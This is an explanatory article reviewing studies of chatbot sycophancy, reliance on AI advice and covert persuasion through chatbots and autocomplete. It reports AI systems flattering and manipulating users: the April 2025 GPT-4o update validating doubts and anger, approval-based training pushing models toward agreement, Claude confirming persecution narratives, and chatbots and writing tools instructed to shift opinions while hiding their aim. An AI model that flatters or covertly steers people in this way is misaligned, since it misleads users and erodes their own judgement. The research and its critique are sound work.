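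People did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. An automated grader rated how consequential the advice was, how hard its effects would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people do not adjust their reliance to the risks. But the researchers did not vary the stakes experimentally, and a person with a serious problem may have received sensible advice, such as to see a doctor. A second model screened every reply for harmful advice, and a manual review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful.

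The study did not vary the chatbot's warmth, so it can't show how much rapport contributed. The researchers found no link between a chatbot's overall sycophancy score and whether people followed its advice. When they later examined the parts of that score separately, they found that people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to have followed its advice. They had not planned this analysis, and people inclined to take advice may also draw more flattery from a chatbot.

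### No lasting gain in well-being

The trials found little sign that people kept returning to a chatbot because it improved their lives, which would have made their reliance less worrying. In the advice study, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately after the conversations than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. Those who said they had followed it may have been ready to make changes anyway.

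Here too, people whose model had access to their personal information reported slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those whose model did not, but they were no better off than the hobby group.

Four weeks of daily conversations gave a similar result. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.53 points more than relationship-avoiding models did, but this benefit shrank over the month. They detected no effect on emotional health, which included anxiety and depression, or on social health, which included loneliness. After the month, people who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had debated politics. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and that the political ones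 did some good, though this comparison was not randomized either.

A dedicated companion app had no clear overall effect either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had a greater effect on how they dealt with friends and family. Those who most wanted company at the start were the most likely to see it as humanlike.

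## Agreement that feels like understanding: sycophantic chatbots

In Kirk and colleagues' trials, the steering vector that made chatbots friendlier also made them more sycophantic, so some of what people experienced as understanding may have been agreement. Suppose Mira tells the chatbot that she has stopped answering her sister's messages. To show understanding, the chatbot might mention how tired she sounds, or ask whether her sister knows how bad things have become. A sycophantic chatbot would tell her that she has every right to protect her peace. That may feel just as good to read, but it shows no grasp of the family's situation, because it only restates Mira's opinion in kinder words.

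Researchers first studied sycophancy as agreement with factual errors, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for replies that affirm the user, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts their statement but still flatters them. This kind of sycophancy is hard to spot because nobody can look up whether such a reply is accurate.

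In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement makes people feel understood. They set up two versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Each of the 391 participants discussed a personal situation with one version. They rated the sycophantic version about half a standard deviation higher than the neutral one on emotional support, which included understanding and care, but no higher on practical advice or new perspectives.

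In another of their experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

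The feeling of being understood also lasted. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, that feeling faded, so the effect of agreement may last longer than that of a friendly manner, though the two trials used different questions and topics. By the end of the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

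Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's advantage over the neutral one as a source of advice. This is some of the better evidence that the feeling matters, but it has limits. Perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% and good mood for 34%, and the three shares total more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers randomly assigned which chatbot people used but not how understood they felt, so the result doesn't establish that the feeling caused the preference. The result is also about whom people would ask for advice, not whether the advice changed their minds.

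### How training on approval produces agreement

A company can train a chatbot to flatter users without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company first trains a basic language model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

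The result depends on what earns a high score. OpenAI's criteria include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers can measure liking directly, from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. They can also train a second model, called a preference model, on people's past choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer.

As an invented example, suppose users approve of 80% of replies that take their side in a quarrel and 70% of replies that raise an objection. Few users would notice their bias. But the training program compares scores across a huge number of replies, so a small, steady difference is enough to push the model towards taking the user's side. The scores don't show whether users approved of a reply because it was right or because it was pleasant.

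The timing makes this worse, because Mira would rate the reply seconds after reading it, long before she knew whether ignoring her sister had been a good idea. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most training data for preference models records short-term preferences like hers, so a model can become better at pleasing people without serving their longer-term interests.

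### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models sided with the user on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

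The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026) gives an example from the Reddit set. Someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

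Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the Reddit posts and read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

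| Experiment | Participants | Sycophantic minus disapproving: being in the right | Sycophantic minus disapproving: willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the label named an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and have already formed a view. Willingness to repair fell by half a point, or about 10%. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though it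 is not the same as apologising to a friend.

One explanation is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A reader could therefore become more sure of themselves without having read anything false.

People also thought better of the chatbot that had taken their side. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return with a similar question. A company would collect these reactions as good feedback.

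Participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher when it was labelled as written by a human, much as in the labelling experiments on empathy. But the sycophantic reply shifted their judgement about as much when it was labelled as written by a machine. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference to how far their judgements moved.

The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of agreeing with people and of telling them they were wrong. If the disapproving chatbot made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been, flattery did less harm than the table suggests.

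Ibrahim and colleagues later compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones in a study of 1,099 people, with more reassuring results. After one conversation about a conflict, people with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person any more than the neutral group did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, such as feeling in the right and wanting to apologise, so this result doesn't overturn them. But it suggests that flattery has narrower effects than a comparison with open criticism would imply.

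### Why agreement looks impartial

Participants in the Cheng experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This matters because a flatterer's agreement, unlike an impartial adviser's, isn't evidence that someone is right, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

Mira thinks there is a 60% chance that she has treated her sister fairly. She asks a level-headed friend, who would say "you were fair" in 80% of cases where it was true and in 30% of cases where it was not. The friend says it. By the standard rule for updating a probability, her confidence should now be

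(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 80%

A chatbot that says "you were fair" to everyone gives her no evidence, so her confidence should stay at 60%. But if she mistakes the chatbot for someone like her friend, her confidence will also rise to 80%. If she asks again in different words and treats the second answer as fresh evidence, it will rise to 91%. She has reasoned correctly at each step, and her only mistake was about what kind of adviser she had.

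*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 paper by Batista and Griffiths, argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's beliefs by giving them replies that lean towards what they already think. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, in which agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. Such models show that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real users. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence from people. In their experiment that varied the label, sycophantic replies had a greater effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective.

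Political opinions allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare how biased a chatbot seemed to people with how far it moved their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. They gave it no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

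*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation on a subject many Americans had made up their minds about long ago.

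The two chatbots thus moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, but participants viewed the disagreeing one as highly biased and the sycophantic one as unbiased, although both had instructions to take a side. People seem to have judged bias by how far the chatbot's position was from their own, which is a poor way to detect bias in a chatbot that starts from their existing views.

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some sycophantic and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who had talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation instead explained how much people enjoyed the conversation.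 This suggests that the one-sided selection of facts, rather than the validation, changed people's opinions. Rapport could still matter indirectly, by bringing people back for more one-sided facts.

The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own traits, such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such difference between their sycophantic and neutral groups after three weeks of personal advice. The work by Rathje and colleagues was still a preprint in January 2026, so it had not yet been peer reviewed for a journal.

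### Warm models that make more mistakes

In these experiments, researchers told the chatbots to agree. A developer might get a similar result by accident when trying to make a chatbot kinder. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original version.

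An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), contains the instructions for rewriting ordinary replies in a warm style. The rewritten replies had to show empathy specific to the person's situation, offer sincere reassurance, validate feelings and use an inclusive "we", as if speaking to a trusted friend. They also had to preserve every factual detail, so the models probably did not pick up new errors from false statements in the replies.

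The warm models still made more errors. On tasks where a wrong answer could have serious consequences, their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability, which may also be when people are most likely to want a warm reply. In a statement about the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) said the warm models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an "interesting response".

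The study shows that making a model warmer can change the content of its answers as well as their tone. It tested models but did not measure whether anyone believed their answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

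OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it found no evidence that memory does so in general. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

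OpenAI's required pre-release tests missed the problem because none of them checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The episode fits the explanation that seeking users' approval makes chatbots more likely to agree with them, since OpenAI used user ratings both as a reward during training and as grounds for releasing the model.

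It is also a real case of unplanned influence, about which Klenk disagrees with Susser and colleagues. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI recognised the flattery within days, partly from users' feedback. A model that flattered people somewhat less might have passed the same tests and stayed in use, and people would have had little reason to complain.

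### What happened in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They call a person disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The study covers more than sycophancy, including users who had Claude write series of romantic messages and advise them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

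Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic", although it had only one side of the story. Such problems were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

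Users tended to like these conversations at the time. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training a chatbot on either user ratings or this model's scores could therefore make the problem worse.

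Some people felt differently later. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. We can't tell from these remarks how common regret is, because people who were happy with a message had little reason to report back, and people who fell out with someone over it may never have mentioned it to Claude.

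These rates are uncertain because a language model classified the conversations, to protect users' privacy, and even a small error rate can distort a count of rare events. Suppose 600 of the 1.5 million conversations were severe and the model found them all. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 2,500 of the rest, it would add about 600 false alarms, and half of the conversations it labeled severe would be mislabeled. It could also miss harm that built up over weeks, because it read each conversation separately.

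A transcript also doesn't show what a person values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly report the potential for disempowerment. They stress that deferring to someone's advice is not harmful in itself. A shy person who asks for help with a message may still be saying exactly what they mean. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show that Claude changed anyone's beliefs. Some users may have already held their convictions and would have kept them anyway.

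### Whether newer models flatter less

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to them, because the mix of people who left ratings may also have changed.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for holding it back. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether these measures have worked, because much of the research with human participants used GPT-4o. Even the three-week study from early 2026 used a version from November 2024.

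*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026), a November report on seven models, describes tests in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The share of replies affirming the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% across models, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. An older test that Iyer describes found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That test also counted cases where the model gave way to a user's correct answer, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether chatbots have improved.

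The best current models can evidently resist a user who insists that a square has five sides. This is little evidence of whether they would tell Mira to call her sister, because the quarrel, unlike the number of sides on a square, has no correct answer that developers can train towards.

### Is it influence if you already agreed?

A chatbot can influence people even when it has no direction of its own and only follows their lead. People have always sought out friends and newspapers that agree with them, but the test for influence is whether they end up with different views from a comparison group. In the political experiments, the chatbot had no preset side, yet participants left with firmer and more extreme views than people who had talked about pets.

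Researchers can also easily miss this kind of influence. If a supporter of gun control moves from 70 to 73 on a 100-point scale and an opponent moves from 30 to 27, the average stays at 50, so a study that measured only average opinion would find no change. Rathje and colleagues could detect this kind of change because they measured how extreme each person's view was.

The user may find the change even harder to see, because people who become more certain of an old opinion can't remember thinking otherwise, as people who switch sides can. If someone asked Mira whether the chatbot had affected her decision about her sister, she could honestly answer that she had already made up her mind. These experiments don't show how many people would give that answer, because seeing a chatbot as unbiased is not quite the same as denying that it had any effect.

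It is also uncertain how strongly ordinary chatbots push in this direction. In the gun-control experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a contrary argument from the data editor of the *Financial Times*, that AI systems tend to draw users towards mainstream and expert opinion. Chatbots could have both effects, depending on the subject. A chatbot can draw on plenty of expert opinion about gun laws or vaccines, but it may have only one sister's account of a quarrel between two sisters.

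## Changed opinions that went unreported: moral talks and writing suggestions

A sycophantic chatbot leaves people more certain of what they already thought. Other researchers have tested whether an AI system can move people away from their first opinion without their noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues used a sympathetic conversation about right and wrong. A group that includes Mor Naaman of Cornell University used autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish people's sentences as they type. The comparison is useful because people can feel some rapport with a sympathetic chatbot, but hardly any with autocomplete.

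### Talking people towards the middle

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and had each judge eight scenes of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and said how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud in Chinese and reading its replies, and rated the same scene again. The experimenter said he or she understood no Chinese, so that participants could speak freely. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenes again.

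For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the person's rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. For the other four scenes, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

In their instructions, the researchers described the persuasive chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". They told it to express understanding and restate the person's reasons before adding a new consideration, and never to reveal which way it was trying to move the person's opinion. It might mention the pressure the manager was under or the chance to reverse his decision if the person condemned him, or ask about the colleagues he had passed over if the person dismissed the matter.

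The table shows the average ratings from the 26 people who came back after two weeks and whom the chatbot had pushed in opposite directions on different scenes.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

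The other 21 had rated none of their four discussed scenes below 5. With them included, the ratings in the leniency group fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. On average, people who had found a scene quite immoral still did, but less so. The effect on punishment was weaker and inconsistent, which Teng and colleagues attribute to their instructions targeting only the immorality ratings.

The paper's title refers to "moral values", which is a large claim to base on ratings of eight scenes. The researchers chose scenes that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. Opinions about a teammate who passes the ball only to his friends may be easier to shift than opinions about torture.

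### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Suppose someone's rating of the manager averages 6 but varies from 5 to 7 depending on her mood and which of her own bosses she has in mind. If researchers select the days when she says 7 and ask her again a month later, her new answers will average 6. Her rating seems to have dropped by a point, though nobody persuaded her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

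This matters here because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and ratings would tend to move the same way by chance. The steady average for the control scenes doesn't rule this out, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising would cancel out in the average.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenes into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below 5. Neither set's ratings moved significantly over the five minutes of chat about cats and dogs, probably because people remembered the numbers they had just given. The ratings that the persuasive chatbot tried to change did move significantly, so regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the immediate shift.

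After two weeks they have mostly forgotten it, and the evidence is less clear. The control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly between the second and third measurements, although no chatbot had discussed those scenes. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it also means that the gap between the two groups of ratings narrowed. Measuring how much of the chatbot's effect lasted would require checking whether, from the first measurement to the third, ratings of the discussed scenes fell further than those of control scenes that started equally high. The researchers do not report that comparison.

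Another explanation is that people thought harder. Someone who spends five minutes considering the manager's side and five considering his colleagues' might end up with a more moderate view, whichever way the chatbot leans. The control conversations can't rule this out, because they were about something else. It would have helped to have the chatbot try to raise some of the ratings that were already high, since neither reflection nor chance would be expected to raise them.

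### Did the effect grow?

According to the paper's abstract, the effect became stronger over the two weeks. The averages in the table moved slightly further, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant for either direction.

The claim that the effect grew is based on Cohen's d, which measures an average difference in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely the values spread. Teng and colleagues calculated an overall persuasion score, which was how far each rating had moved in the chatbot's direction as a share of the first rating, and compared it with the movement in the control scenes. They report a d of 0.181 immediately after the conversations and 0.413 at follow-up, so the effect appears to have more than doubled.

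These values don't fit the test results printed beside them. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual formula for an experiment that measures the same people under two conditions:

d = t ÷ √n

Here t is the result of the statistical test and n is the number of people. Immediately after the conversations, t was 3.514 with 51 people, which gives a d of about 0.49. At follow-up, t was 2.081 with 45 people, so by this measure the effect shrank to about 0.31.

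The paper's separate values of d for each direction are also odd. For strictness, d supposedly rose from 1.576 to 2.269, which would be enormous. These numbers look like the standard deviations of the changes, which the researchers should have divided by. Doing so gives 0.79 and then 0.65 for strictness, and 0.54 and then 0.51 for leniency, which closely match the paper's significance levels. Other versions of d would give somewhat different values, but all of them would support the immediate shift and none would establish that it grew.

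### Liking a chatbot and missing its aim

After each conversation, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was. The persuasive and neutral chatbots got similar ratings. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the influence.

This is indirect evidence at best. Nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had taken a side or changed their view, although other researchers asked this of people shopping for books. A participant may have seen that the chatbot was making excuses for the manager and liked it anyway. It is also unclear what "convincing" meant to participants who had talked with the chatbot about cats. Someone who rates a scene 8 and then rates it 7 five minutes later has probably noticed the change, even if they attribute it to their own reflection and not to the chatbot.

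The experiment also can't show whether rapport helped, because the instructions made both chatbots empathetic and there was no brusque persuader to compare with the kind one.

### Grey text at the end of a sentence

Three years earlier, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that a writing tool could shift opinions without any conversation. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, offered to continue the text whenever they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept its words with the tab key or keep typing. A hidden instruction made the model argue in favor of social media with some participants and against it with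 others.

The researchers presented the assistant as a tool and gave it no personality. Participants' comments gave no sign that they felt they owed it anything.

People who wrote with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly, but the assistant also influenced what people wrote when they took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so they were not simply letting the assistant write for them.

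A survey after the writing task found a smaller change in what people said they believed. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when these matched their own view, compared with 30% when they opposed it. People in the gun-control experiments also mistakenly described the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased.

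Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed people's argument. About 34% of those whose assistant shared their view said it had, compared with about 20% of those whose assistant opposed it. Most people reported no influence, and many of them may have been right, because a rise from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to change their mind, which is fewer than the number who said they were influenced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook a tool's bias, but weaker evidence that the people whose minds changed didn't notice the influence.

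### Why writers feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed each person's session and stopped at the assistant's suggestions to ask what they had been thinking.

Writers normally pause to think of their next point, and the assistant made its suggestions during that pause. Participants then checked whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than thinking of their own idea, which was less work. Many accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Participants often reworded the suggested text or added an example from their own lives, which made the point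 partly theirs.

Participants felt free throughout because they could delete whatever they disliked. "I didn't feel any pressure as I can always change it," said one, who also saw in the replay that the essay had drifted from a neutral position. Another denied being influenced, citing the suggestions they had rejected. But participants could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered. Even someone who noticed the slant and argued against it was still writing about the assistant's topics.

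Bhat and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants were assigned at random, so the participants' own interests can't explain the difference. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time saved reading and judging the suggestions.

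This fits the theory of reactance, although being able to delete suggestions kept these writers from resisting, whereas with Mira it was a sympathetic message. Three of the 19 did feel pushed and found the assistant intrusive, but this had little to do with coldness. One of them, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible so that no suggestion could appear.

### Warnings that made no difference

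The arguments in writing suggestions don't seem to fully explain why the suggestions change people's minds. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested this in the first of two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

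The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways. Still, the result agrees with what Bhat's interviewees described.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", after which the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel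 and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

The researchers warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that she had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped against misinformation. She wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion to work.

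The early warning didn't protect these participants, which suggests that recognising a persuasion attempt isn't enough to resist it. A warned writer still has to decide what to do with each suggestion, and each one can be true and sensible even when the selection is one-sided. Similarly, knowing about targeted advertising didn't protect Klenk's Zaire.

Warnings have worked better in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who learned that an AI system could be wrong copied fewer of its mistakes when sorting items into categories. In one of the three experiments, though, the warning helped only once people were working alone again, without the system's advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views in a short conversation and was less persuasive when people perceived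 it as politically biased. People may find it easier to resist an open argument than a suggested phrase that continues their own sentence, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle that.

Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons why writing something changes what people think. They may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the arguments they used easier to recall. None of these requires the writer to feel anything for the tool. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations or to show whether the shift lasts.

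### Unnoticed influence without a relationship

One of Bhat's interviewees "loved" the writing assistant, and two others trusted it so much after a few good suggestions that they accepted later ones without reading to the end. This kind of reliance came from agreeing with the suggestions and from how polished the sentences were. The assistant asked the interviewees nothing about themselves and offered no sympathy.

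Most users nevertheless missed the writing assistant's bias, at least as clearly as users of the moral chatbot missed its aim. So when people fail to notice that a chatbot has influenced them, this is no evidence that rapport was the cause. The effect sizes don't help to isolate the role of rapport either. The writing assistant moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale, and the moral chatbot moved them between 0.4 and 1.25 points on a nine-point scale, but the topics and participants were too different for a fair comparison.

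Rapport may still influence people in ways that autocomplete can't. Mira would never have told an email program about the loan. But the fact that she didn't mention the chatbot the next morning doesn't show that its sympathy influenced her, because she could just as easily have forgotten which half of an autocompleted sentence was hers.

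## Book shoppers steered by a chatbot

The moral and writing experiments measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Product choices are easier to count. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book that they expected to receive, while a search page or chatbot promoted some of the titles. The researchers measured whether the promotion affected people's choices, then asked them whether they had noticed any bias.

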